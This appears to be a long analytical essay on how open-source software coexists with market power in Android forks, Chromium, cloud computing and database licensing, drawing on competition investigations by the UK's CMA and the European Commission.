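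Amazon initially sold the phone for $199 with a two-year contract, as much as an iPhone, and cut the price to 99 cents within two months. In October it recorded a $170 million charge, mainly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers. It stopped selling the phone the following year.

Google told the European courts that Fire OS had failed for several reasons, among them the lack of the Play Store. The Commission had found that six of the largest manufacturers refused to build Fire OS devices and told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google. The General Court accepted that there might be other causes, but observed that they weren't independent of Google's policies, because Google deliberately reserved the "must have" Play Store for companies that accepted its terms.

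The phone's price and design also put buyers off, so its failure is weak evidence about forks in general. Amazon's Fire tablets sold much better under the same restrictions. They were cheap, and people bought them for reading and video, much of which Amazon sold. Tablet users could also manage without many of the apps they needed on a phone.

In October 2018, to comply with the Commission's decision, Google began letting manufacturers that preinstalled its apps also sell devices running incompatible Android forks in Europe. It also started charging for the Play Store and other apps there. If the anti-fragmentation agreements had been the only serious obstacle, some large manufacturer should have tried a fork once Google lifted the restriction. None has built a significant European business on one by choice. The lack of Google's apps and services on forks was probably enough to discourage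 them, although Google had also had years to strengthen its position by then.

### Huawei's forced exit

In May 2019 the American government restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and Google stopped licensing its apps for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use Android's open-source code, because anyone can download it. Closed software would not have given it this protection.

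The effect depended on where Huawei sold its phones. In China, Android phones already came without the Play Store, so buyers there lost nothing and Huawei remained a strong competitor. In Europe, new Huawei phones ran the same code but lacked apps that people used every day, which made them a poor choice.

Huawei's overall figures are harder to interpret. It shipped about 240 million smartphones in 2019. It reported that revenue from its consumer business rose by 3% in 2020 and then fell by half in 2021, to 243 billion yuan. Much of that fall had causes other than the loss of Google's Play Store. In 2020 the American government also cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips, and that November Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand.

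Huawei responded with its own system, HarmonyOS. The versions it put on phones from 2021 still used Android code and ran Android apps. The first phone version that did neither was released in October 2024, and Huawei said 15,000 apps and services had been made for it. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that HarmonyOS ran on 17% of the phones sold in China in early 2024, slightly more than Apple's iOS, but on only about 4% worldwide.

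So leaving Google was possible, but it took an exceptional company. In 2021, as its sales collapsed, Huawei spent 143 billion yuan (about $22 billion) on research and development. HarmonyOS accounted for only part of that, but few phone makers have comparable resources. Huawei also had a huge home market where Google's services were absent and local developers had good reason to write apps for its phones. Android's code let Huawei sell working phones until its own system was ready. A manufacturer of ordinary size in Brazil or Poland would have had the same code, but not Huawei's research budget or a home market like China's.

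### Google's tighter hold since 2025

Google used to develop parts of Android in public, where outsiders could follow each change. In March 2025 it moved all of this work to private branches, copies of the code that only Google and its licensed partners can see. It still publishes the source code, but later. The code for a September 2025 update took two months to appear, according to heise online's *Android*.

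Since 2026, Google has published new Android source code only twice a year, in the second and fourth quarters, according to Android Authority. In a notice, the Android Open Source Project said the schedule was meant to support stability and better fit how Google develops the system. The stability argument has some merit, because outsiders who build on unfinished code inherit its faults.

The new schedule has already delayed competitors' access to new functions. In September 2026, Google released an update with new APIs for app developers before publishing the code. GrapheneOS (2026), which makes an independent, security-focused version of Android, called this the first such case since Android 3, the 2011 tablet version. Only Google's Pixel phones had the new APIs at that point, and other Android manufacturers had to wait. Google published the source code in early December. Keverenge (2026)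 reported in *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code* that this was the first full release since June and that the next is not due until mid-2027.

Google can choose when to publish most of Android's source code, or whether to publish it at all, because it wrote most of the code and the licence is permissive. The Linux kernel inside Android is an exception because its copyleft licence requires distributors to publish the source.

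The other change concerns apps from outside the Play Store. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025), a Google vice president, announced that apps would have to be registered by a developer whose identity Google had verified. The rule covers certified devices, which are those Google has approved to carry its apps. Frey compared it to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening, and wrote that developers could still distribute apps wherever they liked.

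Google's security concern is genuine. Frey reported over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play. An identity check makes it harder for criminals to return under a new name after Google removes their fake banking app. The malware figure is weaker evidence about careful independent app stores, because it combines everything people download from outside Google Play.

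After developers objected, Google added a way to install unregistered apps. According to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the owner must find a developer setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and return to the setting. The delay could well stop a scammer who is coaching a victim over the phone, but it will also discourage many people who just want an unregistered app.

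The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They first covered seven app stores, Google's own and those of six phone makers including Samsung and Xiaomi, according to Google's Android Developers site. Google plans to start extending the rules worldwide in January 2027 and eventually to cover every source of apps on certified devices. It told developers that registered apps already account for over 99% of installations. That is reassuring for most users, but a few very popular apps make up much of any such total, and the remaining installations could include those of an activist who needs to stay anonymous.

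None of this restricts the open-source code. A phone maker can still download it, leave out Google's apps and ignore the verification rules, but it then faces the same problem as Amazon and Huawei. Google can set rules for apps it doesn't sell because manufacturers need its certification, which an open licence doesn't entitle them to.

### Chromium: many browsers, one main developer

A browser's engine turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. Google started Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser, in 2008. Chromium also has a permissive licence, and Opera, Brave and Microsoft's Edge all build on its engine. OpenAI joined them in October 2025 with ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in.

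Chromium has made it easier to enter the browser market. Brave can offer a browser that blocks advertisements and trackers by default without writing its own engine, a job at which much larger companies have failed. Forks have also done better in browsers than on phones. Apple forked its WebKit engine from KHTML, a volunteer project, and Google later forked Chromium's engine from WebKit. Both companies had the engineers to maintain a fork and the products to bring it users.

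Microsoft had both too, but in December 2018 it announced that it would give up its own browser engine and rebuild Edge on Chromium. *Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025), a study of what followed, suggests that web developers saw little reason to support a third engine because they already had to make their sites work with Chromium and Apple's WebKit. This resembles the applications barrier that once protected Windows, with websites in place of programs.

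Haese and Peukert compared Chromium with WebKit and Gecko, the engine of Mozilla's Firefox, from 2016 to 2021. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other projects from the change in Chromium over the same period to remove the effect of anything that influenced all the engines equally. Contributions to Chromium rose by 19% relative to the others while Microsoft was preparing its new browser. After the browser's release in January 2020, the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

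Most of the extra work came from Microsoft. Contributions from outside both companies rose by about 6%, although some people had feared that Microsoft's arrival would drive others away. Relative to Google's contributions, however, they rose by 30% before the release and by only 1% after it.

These percentages don't show how unequal the contributors are. The averages in Haese and Peukert's regression imply that on a typical day after the release, Google's accounts made about 139 changes, outsiders made 9 and Microsoft made 3, which gives Google roughly nine in ten. Its true share may be somewhat lower, because the researchers counted every chromium.org address as Google's. Chromium's rules formally treat everyone alike. Two people must review each change, including a "code owner" responsible for that part of the program. Contributors become code owners through their work, so Google, which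 does most of the work, will naturally supply most of them.

Microsoft improved Edge by moving it to Chromium. The browser gained more than 120 functions for web pages that only Chrome had offered, and the average time between releases fell from 203 days to 53. Edge also became more like Chrome, because Microsoft dropped 16 of the 17 functions that only the old Edge had. Pages loaded more slowly in the researchers' tests.

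Edge's market share rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to browsers that don't use Chromium. But the gain came from smaller browsers and Microsoft's own discontinued Internet Explorer, not from Chrome. Haese and Peukert found no significant change in the combined share of Microsoft's two browsers. Open code let Microsoft catch up with Chrome technically but didn't reduce Google's lead in market share.

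Users benefited from better security. A fix to the shared engine can protect everyone who uses a Chromium browser. The number of people reporting flaws in Edge also rose by 271% after the release, though much of the increase may be due to the rewards Microsoft had begun paying for such reports in August 2019.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and tracked contributions before and after a new company joined. Outsiders contributed more afterwards, whether or not a company had started the project, and the increase lasted through the following year. Companies may well choose projects that are already taking off, so their arrival may not have caused all of the growth. Still, the results don't support the common fear that corporate involvement drives volunteers out.

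The case for a shared engine resembles Google's case for Android's compatibility rules. A developer can write a website once and expect it to work in Chrome, Edge, Opera and Brave. Users can switch between these browsers easily because every page looks the same. Chromium would be a success for competition if the difficulty of switching were the only source of power.

Google's power over Chromium comes from deciding how the engine develops. In 2024 it began removing Chrome's older extension system, which the most powerful ad blockers relied on. Google cited security and privacy, but it also sells advertisements. Brave could keep parts of the old system, but its own programmers had to maintain code that Google was deleting, and that work grows with every new version. In an article for ProMarket, a site on competition policy, Haese and Peukert warn that shared cores "can become chokepoints".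 They want competition authorities to ask who maintains an open project and who chooses its features, as well as who sells the products built on it.

The iPhone is probably the main check on Chromium today. Apple has long required iPhone browsers to use WebKit, and it began allowing other engines in the European Union only in 2024. Web developers cannot ignore iPhone owners, so they cannot write for Chromium alone. WebKit is also open source, but this influence comes from Apple's control of a closed phone.

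## Cloud computing built on open software

Google kept control of Android partly by withholding services that phone buyers wanted. Cloud companies depend less on closed code because they rent out data centres, which, unlike software, can't be copied. Their customers could install Linux, Apache and thousands of other free programs on their own machines. Many rent instead, and three companies receive about 61% of what they spend on renting.

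### Why companies rent computers

In the early 2000s a company that ran a website usually bought its own servers. It needed enough for its busiest day, so many sat idle the rest of the year. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage by the gigabyte and computing by the hour through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud followed.

Suppose an online shop needs 20 servers for eleven months of the year and 100 in December. Owning enough servers for December means paying for 1,200 server-months a year, while renting only what it needs means paying for 320. Renting is cheaper unless the monthly rent for a server is more than 3.75 times the monthly cost of owning one. The cloud company can charge much less than that because its customers are busy at different times. A tax adviser, for example, can use the servers that the shop gives up in January. Firms whose servers are equally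 busy all year gain the least from renting. 37signals, a small software company, moved most of its work off Amazon's cloud in 2023 and reported saving well over a million dollars a year.

Free software made cloud services cheaper to run. If an operating system cost $500 a machine, Linux would save $50,000 for a shop with 100 servers and $1 billion for a cloud company with two million. Both save the same amount per machine, so avoiding the licence fee gives neither an advantage over the other.

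The right to change the code is worth far more to a large cloud company than to a small shop. Suppose the cloud company runs two million servers and the shop runs 100, and each server costs $2,000 a year to run. A team of engineers that costs $5 million a year makes Linux run 1% more efficiently. This would save the cloud company $40 million a year and the shop $2,000. Both have the same licence, but only the cloud company has a reason to hire the engineers. Cloud companies do contribute a great deal to Linux, but its copyleft licence doesn't require them to share improvements to software they only run on their own machines.

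Whether cloud customers share in these savings depends on how hard the providers compete. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years investigating that question. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that some prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen, and that customers praised the quality of the services. But Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital (the return investors require for a business of that risk), so free software hasn't forced them to pass on all their savings.

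Open-source software for running an entire cloud exists too. NASA and Rackspace, a company that rented out servers, released OpenStack in 2010 so that anyone with a room full of machines could rent them out much as Amazon did. Hewlett-Packard built a public cloud on OpenStack and closed it in January 2016. Research centres, telephone companies and some smaller clouds still use OpenStack, so it did help new suppliers enter. Hewlett-Packard may have managed its cloud badly, but to match Amazon it would also have needed data centres on several continents and a comparable range of services, which OpenStack's licence could not provide.

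### How concentrated the cloud is

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon received 26% of this, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group's figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX had 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2% each. For these nine companies, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is

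26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² = 1,346

Another twelve companies have about 1% each, and together with all the smaller ones they would add little more than 20 points to the index. An index of about 1,350 is in the range American authorities call moderately concentrated. Seven or eight companies of equal size would produce the same score.

The CMA defined its markets more narrowly and got a very different result. It separated infrastructure as a service, the rental of raw processing, storage and networks, from platform as a service, which adds ready-made tools for building and running applications. In infrastructure, Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% in 2024. Even at the bottom of that range, their squared shares alone add up to 1,800 (30² + 30²), the threshold for a highly concentrated market. At the top, they add up to 3,200.

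| Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Index from these three alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, cloud infrastructure services, third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |
| UK and EEA, infrastructure as a service, 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 1,825–3,300 |
| UK and EEA, platform as a service, 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% | 525–1,400 |

Although the investigation was British, these shares cover both the UK and the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In the UK alone, Amazon and Microsoft each account for up to 40% of customer spending on cloud services, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

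The worldwide figure understates how concentrated the market is for most customers. Synergy's list includes seven Chinese companies that together hold about 10% of the market and do most of their business in China. Alibaba's popularity in Hangzhou doesn't give a hospital in Leeds more choice about where to store patient records. Excluding the Chinese companies and recalculating the other shares raises the index to about 1,650.

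The low score for platform services is also misleading because the many independent companies that sell them depend on rented infrastructure, as the CMA pointed out. For example, a company that sells a database running on Amazon's machines competes with Amazon's own databases while paying Amazon rent. The CMA therefore considered these companies only a limited constraint on the owners of the infrastructure.

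SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in 2026, SpaceX by buying the AI developer xAI and Anthropic by selling access to its Claude models. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is another recent arrival. Together the three took about 7% of the market, or nearly $12 billion in one quarter. New companies can still enter the cloud business if they have enough money and something new to sell.

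Their arrival doesn't help ordinary customers much. A bank can't move its payroll system to Anthropic, which rents much of its computing from larger companies. The CMA found in 2025 that renting AI chips was no substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure and that the customers were mostly a few AI model developers. This fits Farrell and Klemperer's expectation that switching costs leave room for small entrants that serve new demand. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that some would merge.

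Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year, but its cloud sales rose by 39%, to $46 billion. The market was growing so fast that Amazon's share could fall even if it kept all its customers.

### What the British investigation found

The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in the cloud was not working well, partly because of scale. A new infrastructure company must build data centres and networks before it earns anything, and it can't recover most of that money if it fails. Larger companies also have lower average costs and offer a wider range of services, which customers look for when choosing a supplier. If this let Amazon and Microsoft charge even 5% too much, British customers would overpay by around £500 million a year on spending of £10.5 billion. The CMA gave that sum as an illustration and did not estimate the actual overcharge.

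Another obstacle was the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a cloud. It most affects small customers and those who store a lot of data relative to their total bill. The CMA found that the fee also makes suppliers less eager to compete for one another's customers, because a rival's offer has to cover it.

There were also technical barriers. Each cloud has its own features and its own commands for using them, and staff who know one system may not know another. Data also takes time to travel between two companies' data centres, which matters for a program that queries a database hundreds of times a second.

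The fourth problem involved only Microsoft. Many firms depend on its software, including Windows Server and the SQL Server database, and want to run it in whichever cloud they choose. Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for some of these products than it charged some customers on its own cloud. It also kept certain products off its rivals' clouds and usually didn't let customers use their existing licences there. This problem comes from closed software. Linux and open-source databases let a firm avoid it, but only if the firm can do without Microsoft's products, and the CMA found that many customers couldn't or wouldn't switch.

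The CMA did not accept every complaint. Smaller rivals objected to free credits, which large cloud providers use to attract new customers, but the CMA saw no harm from them at present. It also cleared discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, because competitors could profitably match them.

Fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud providers each year. Many told the CMA that the costs of switching, or of using several clouds, outweighed the benefits. Many also said they valued what they were getting, so the low rate could reflect satisfaction. Good prices could also be keeping customers from leaving, but Amazon's and Microsoft's high returns suggest that the threat of losing customers hasn't pushed prices down very far. Large customers often use more than one cloud, though they generally spend most of their money with a single supplier.

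Amazon and Microsoft told the CMA that they already had good reason to make their clouds work with others, because some customers would refuse to buy from a supplier they couldn't leave. The CMA's *Technical barriers working paper* (2024) accepted that customers value this but doubted that it gave suppliers enough incentive. A company that makes it easier to move can win customers from rivals, but it can also lose its own or have to cut prices to keep them, and the company with the most customers has the most to lose. Microsoft said in *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) that its latest changes would ensure UK customers "can continue to move" their work between clouds, which implies that they already could.

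### What Kubernetes can move

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines, is a good test of how much open code helps cloud customers leave their provider. Google released it in 2014, when its own cloud was far behind Amazon's. Going by Spolsky's argument about complements, Google may have wanted to make applications easy to move between clouds, so that Amazon's lead would be worth less and Google could compete for customers on the quality of its data centres. Amazon and Microsoft now also offer Kubernetes as a managed service, installing and maintaining it for a fee.

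To use Kubernetes, programmers first pack each program into a container, a bundle that includes the other software the program needs. The container then runs the same way on almost any Linux machine with the right kind of processor. Next they write a file describing the result they want, such as three copies of a payment program, each with two gigabytes of memory, and a replacement for any copy that fails. Kubernetes chooses the machines, starts the copies and keeps checking on them. Because the file doesn't depend on Amazon's own commands for starting a machine, a firm can use nearly the same file on Google's cloud or its own servers.

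Much of what a working business uses isn't in those files. Its customer records usually sit in separate storage, since programmers treat containers as disposable. Someone has to copy the records, check the copies and keep them up to date until the new system takes over.

The firm also has to rebuild its identities and permissions, the rules that let the payment program read card details and prevent the newsletter program from doing so. Each cloud has its own system for these rules, and an error in translating between systems can make a rule too strict, which stops the application, or too loose, which exposes the data.

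Only part of a firm's networking setup carries over when it changes clouds. A Kubernetes file can specify a load balancer, which spreads traffic across several machines, but each cloud supplies its own version with its own settings. The firm also has to set up its private addresses and firewalls again.

Databases are often the hardest part of moving a program between clouds. A program written for DynamoDB, a database that Amazon offers only as its own service, will start in a container on Google's cloud, but Google doesn't offer DynamoDB, so programmers have to rewrite the code that stores and retrieves data. An open-source database avoids much of this work, even when a cloud company runs it for the customer. Staff must still learn how the new cloud works.

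The CMA similarly concluded in its working paper that Kubernetes and Terraform, a tool for describing a system of rented machines in text files, may help customers use more than one cloud but don't fully overcome the difficulties. The evidence gave "a clear picture" of technical challenges that put customers off switching clouds, but it was more mixed on using several at once. Some customers reported few problems with using several clouds because they used open interfaces and software that runs on any cloud.

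This evidence comes from customers' accounts rather than timed migrations. The paper came early in the investigation, but the final decision confirmed that technical barriers lock customers in. The CMA also found that customers choose how far to lock themselves in. Some accept lock-in to get convenient services that only one cloud offers, while others do the extra work of running their own portable software. Kubernetes makes it cheaper to remain able to switch clouds, but customers have to plan for it from the start and pay engineers to maintain it.

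The CMA is still studying the matter. In November 2026 it asked developers how they use Kubernetes and identity systems and how easily they can switch, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

### The cost of one migration

Suppose a British firm pays Amazon $600,000 a year for cloud services, and another cloud would do the same job for $480,000, saving $120,000 a year. The firm has 200 terabytes of data, runs its programs on Kubernetes and relies on one proprietary Amazon database. The tasks below are the parts of the move that Kubernetes doesn't eliminate. The hours are assumptions, because customers vary too much for any example to be typical.

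| Task | Hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Move the containers | 300 | $30,000 |
| Rebuild identities and permissions | 500 | $50,000 |
| Rebuild the network and monitoring | 400 | $40,000 |
| Replace the proprietary database | 1,500 | $150,000 |
| Copy and check the data | 300 | $30,000 |
| Retrain staff | 500 | $50,000 |
| Total | 3,500 | $350,000 |

The firm also runs both systems for two months, which adds $80,000 in rent for the new cloud and brings the total to $430,000. For years Amazon's list price for moderate amounts of outgoing data was 9 cents a gigabyte. At that price, moving 200,000 gigabytes would cost another $18,000. Under terms Amazon and Microsoft introduced in the UK in March 2026, customers who switch providers pay nothing to move their data.

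Abolishing the egress fee would let the firm recover its costs less than two months sooner, after three years and seven months instead of about three years and nine months.

Kubernetes makes a bigger difference. If the firm had run its programs with Amazon's own tools, moving the programs might have taken 1,500 hours instead of 300, and the firm would have needed another year to recover the cost. An open-source database would have helped even more. Moving one might have taken 200 hours instead of 1,500, which would have cut the total cost to $300,000 and the time to recover it to two and a half years.

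These sums also limit what Amazon can charge customers who stay. If the firm plans three years ahead, Amazon can charge up to $623,000 a year before the firm would save money by leaving. With the open-source database, the limit drops to $580,000, so Amazon would have to cut its current price by $20,000 to keep the customer.

The egress fee matters far more to a company with an archive of video. Moving five million gigabytes at a bulk price of 5 cents each would cost $250,000, possibly more than all the engineering would. The fee also matters to a firm that wants to use two clouds permanently. If the firm in the example kept its data at Amazon and sent 50 terabytes a month to a better analysis program elsewhere, it would pay $54,000 a year at 9 cents a gigabyte, which could easily exceed the benefit of using that program.

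AI may reduce the engineering cost of switching. The CMA expects coding agents to make switching easier, "at least to a degree". If the agents halved the hours for every task except retraining, the firm's total would fall from $430,000 to $280,000, a much larger saving than free egress brings. Someone would still have to check that the new permissions were safe and that no records were missing.

### What Britain did

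The July 2025 decision recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in the cloud. This designation would let the regulator write binding rules for each company. On 25 March 2026 the CMA's board chose to rely on voluntary changes for the time being and to review progress after six months.

Microsoft and Amazon agreed to waive egress fees for customers who are switching for at least 180 days, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. The waiver now covers customers who move a single service as well as those who leave altogether. The companies also promised to charge customers who use several clouds at once no more than the cost of moving the data, and to write both this limit and the waiver into UK contracts. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to deal with requests from customers and competitors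 for better ways of connecting.

The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* describes earlier free switching schemes, including one that Microsoft had announced by March 2024. Civo, a small British cloud company, had dropped egress fees entirely by September 2024. The earlier schemes had shorter deadlines, so they are a limited test of free switching. Still, few customers were leaving their providers when the CMA finished its investigation in 2025, as one would expect if engineering costs usually matter more than the fee.

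Civo's chief executive, Mark Boost, criticized the voluntary approach in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, saying that arrangements outside the formal regime "will not provide real impact". Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, defended the board's choice in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* as sensible and pragmatic, partly because voluntary changes reduce the risk of unintended effects. A badly written rule could indeed force every cloud to offer the same few features. But a company can choose voluntary changes that cost it little, and lower egress fees may well be one.

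The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, which may matter more to Microsoft's profits. It therefore decided to open a formal investigation into the company's business software in May. When the results of the cloud review came on 16 October 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the CMA's view that AWS and Microsoft had cut switching fees but had to do more. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reported that obstacles remained to switching and to using several clouds. On the same day, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) set out a plan to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, which would allow the regulator to act directly on the licensing terms.

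### What the European Union did

The European Union chose binding rules. Its Data Act has applied to cloud companies of every size since September 2025. The Act forbids technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching and will abolish switching fees from 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. Several of the British commitments copy what the Act already required, including the limit on charges for customers who use several clouds.

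The Digital Markets Act imposes further duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. A company normally qualifies if it meets certain size tests and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the European Union. No cloud service had met these user thresholds. Cloud companies mostly sell to other businesses under large contracts, which makes individual users hard to count, as Kirkwood (2026) notes in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*.

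The European Commission can also designate a company after an investigation, and in November 2025 it opened one into each of the two largest clouds. In its provisional findings, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it cited lock-in and high switching costs, and considered AI tools a decisive factor in how businesses choose a cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in that choice, though it expected the role to grow.

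On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. According to its announcement, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, they have six months to comply. The Commission based its decision on their size, their leading position over nearly two decades and the dependence of many businesses on them. Both clouds run a lot of open-source software, but the Commission was concerned with what the companies had built around it, and singled out "proprietary technical features" as an obstacle to leaving.

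Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objected that regulators had ignored Google's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Amazon had already argued in June that designation could deter investment and innovation in Europe (ITPro, *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation*). Less investment might leave Europeans with fewer data centres to choose from, but demand for computing is growing so fast that a duty to let customers leave seems unlikely to make building them there unprofitable.

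Microsoft's complaint is better supported. Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% in a year, compared with 48% for Azure. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and supports the designations, also warned in *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* that leaving Google out could give it an unfair advantage. But the law requires an entrenched position, and the CMA had put Google's share of infrastructure in the UK and EEA at no more than 10% in 2024.

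A deeper objection is that a cloud isn't a gateway. *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a paper from ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argues that the Commission confused gatekeeping with size. An app store stands between a developer and the people who buy the app. A shop that rents servers from Amazon reaches shoppers through its own website, and they don't know or care whose servers it uses. The Commission's case is stronger on lock-in, since the shop can't easily switch providers if Amazon raises its prices.

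The Act's existing rules may not do much about that. They require gatekeepers to let users transfer their data continuously and in real time, and forbid them from hindering switching between software services on their platforms. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But Kirkwood points out that the European Union wrote few of the Act's other provisions with the cloud in mind. The right to its data could make copying cheaper for the firm in the example, but copying was one of its smaller costs, and the firm would still have to rebuild its permissions and replace its database. In a third investigation, the Commission is examining whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud.

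## Databases that cloud companies sold as services

A firm that keeps its records in an open-source database can run the same program on another cloud, which removes one of the largest obstacles to moving. But someone has to install security fixes, make backups and restore the system when a machine fails. Cloud companies do this for a fee, and an open licence lets them do it without paying the people who wrote the program. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis, which had each built a business on one such program, changed their licences between 2018 and 2024 to stop this.

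### Why copyleft missed hosted software

Ordinary copyleft takes effect only when someone distributes copies of a program. A cloud company keeps the program on its own servers and sends its customers only the results of their queries.

The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes how this affects a program's original author. If another developer improves the program and runs the better version on a server without ever releasing it, the original author cannot use the improvements, even though they build on the author's own work.

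Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, pointed out in *Open Source Paradigm Shift* (2004) that Google and Amazon ran on Linux but were "fiercely proprietary", and that the GPL did not constrain them because such companies "never distribute any software". Publishing their code would not have helped much, because someone with all of Google's source code would still need the means to copy and index the entire web.

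O'Reilly expected profits to move from software to the services around it. His example was BIND, the free program behind the internet's domain name system. Its maintainer had scraped by for two decades on donations and consulting fees, while registering domain names became a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Government contracts made that business a near-monopoly, so it is an imperfect precedent for databases, but the developers of popular databases later made much the same complaint, that others were making most of the money from their software.

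At a conference that July, O'Reilly warned that open software "does not guarantee freedom" when applications depend on "network effects and data lock-in" (Galli, 2004, *OReilly*). He wanted open-source developers to set standards for users' control of their data. His warning about network effects fits search engines and online marketplaces better than databases, where the difficulty of switching matters more.

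Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project, was more concerned with control than with profit. In *Who does that server really serve?*, first published in *Boston Review* in 2010, he argued that people who let someone else's server do their computing lose control of it even if all the software is free. Free programs on a server, he wrote, "liberate the server operator, but not the server's users". The users have no copy to study or change, they must hand over their data, and the operator can alter the program whenever it likes.

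Stallman did not object to renting a machine and choosing the software on it, because the customer still controls the computing. By his test, a firm keeps its freedom if it installs a database on a server rented from Amazon, but loses it if it buys the same database as a managed service. He advised refusing such services. Following that advice is expensive for a small firm with no database administrator, and most businesses have ignored it.

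Under the Affero GPL, a company that lets people use a program over a network has to offer them the source code only if it has modified the program, according to the licence's wording in *Do I need to provide access to source code*. A cloud company that runs the program unchanged therefore doesn't have to share anything. If it does modify the program, it can still keep its separate tools for backups, monitoring and billing private, and those tools are much of what makes a service convenient. The licence doesn't require it to pay the author in either case.

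The GNU Project accepts that having a program's source code gives users no control over the server running it, and that users can't tell from the source code what other software is examining their data. It sees no "sensible way" to solve this through a program's licence.

### MongoDB's licence and Amazon's imitation

MongoDB is a database that stores records as flexible documents instead of rows in fixed tables. On 16 October 2018, the company behind it switched new versions from the Affero GPL to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). MongoDB (2018) said it had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade. Its chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, complained that cloud companies could too easily "capture all of the value while contributing little back to the community".

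Under the section of the SSPL quoted in MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ*, anyone who offers the program as a service must publish the source code of everything used to provide it, including the software for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, so that a user could run the same service. The table compares what a company must publish under each kind of licence if it runs a program for customers but never distributes it.

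| Licence | If it runs the program unchanged | If it modifies the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ordinary GPL | Nothing | Nothing |
| Affero GPL | Nothing | The modified program |
| SSPL | The program and all the software used to provide the service | The same, including its changes |

Large cloud companies were unlikely to accept the terms in the last row, which could require them to publish much of the software that runs their clouds. MongoDB does not have to follow these terms because it owns the copyright, so it can sell its own managed service, Atlas, without publishing the tools behind it. In practice, the SSPL reserves the hosting business for MongoDB and companies that buy a separate licence from it.

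MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative for approval and withdrew it when rejection became likely. The definition of open source forbids restrictions on any line of business, including hosting. *Imported Rant* (2024), a blog post defending the licence, dismisses this objection as scaremongering by large cloud companies, arguing that the only meaningful difference from the GPL is one section that makes things harder for them. The licence did hurt firms that wanted to choose among several hosts, though not firms that ran MongoDB for their own use.

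Atlas customers don't gain the freedoms Stallman had in mind either. MongoDB says in its FAQ that they "do not run the MongoDB database" and that its licence therefore doesn't cover them. They depend on MongoDB for their computing much as they would on Amazon.

On 9 January 2019, less than three months after the licence change, Amazon launched DocumentDB, a rival that did not use MongoDB's server code. Amazon wrote it to imitate the responses of a MongoDB server so that customers could keep their existing programs, according to Amazon's *Fully managed MongoDB compatible database service designed from the ground up* (2019). The company said customers often used only a fraction of MongoDB's functions, so an incomplete copy was good enough for many of them.

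MongoDB's chief executive, Dev Ittycheria, called AWS's MongoDB-compatible database a "poor imitation", and MongoDB's shares fell by nearly 7% that day, according to Channel Futures' *AWS Challenges MongoDB with New Cloud-Based Database*. Amazon said development had taken more than two years, so it must have started while MongoDB was still under the Affero GPL. These dates don't support the claim in Computer Weekly's *AWS pushes Mongo DB compatible alternative as licences change* that the launch was a response to the new licence.

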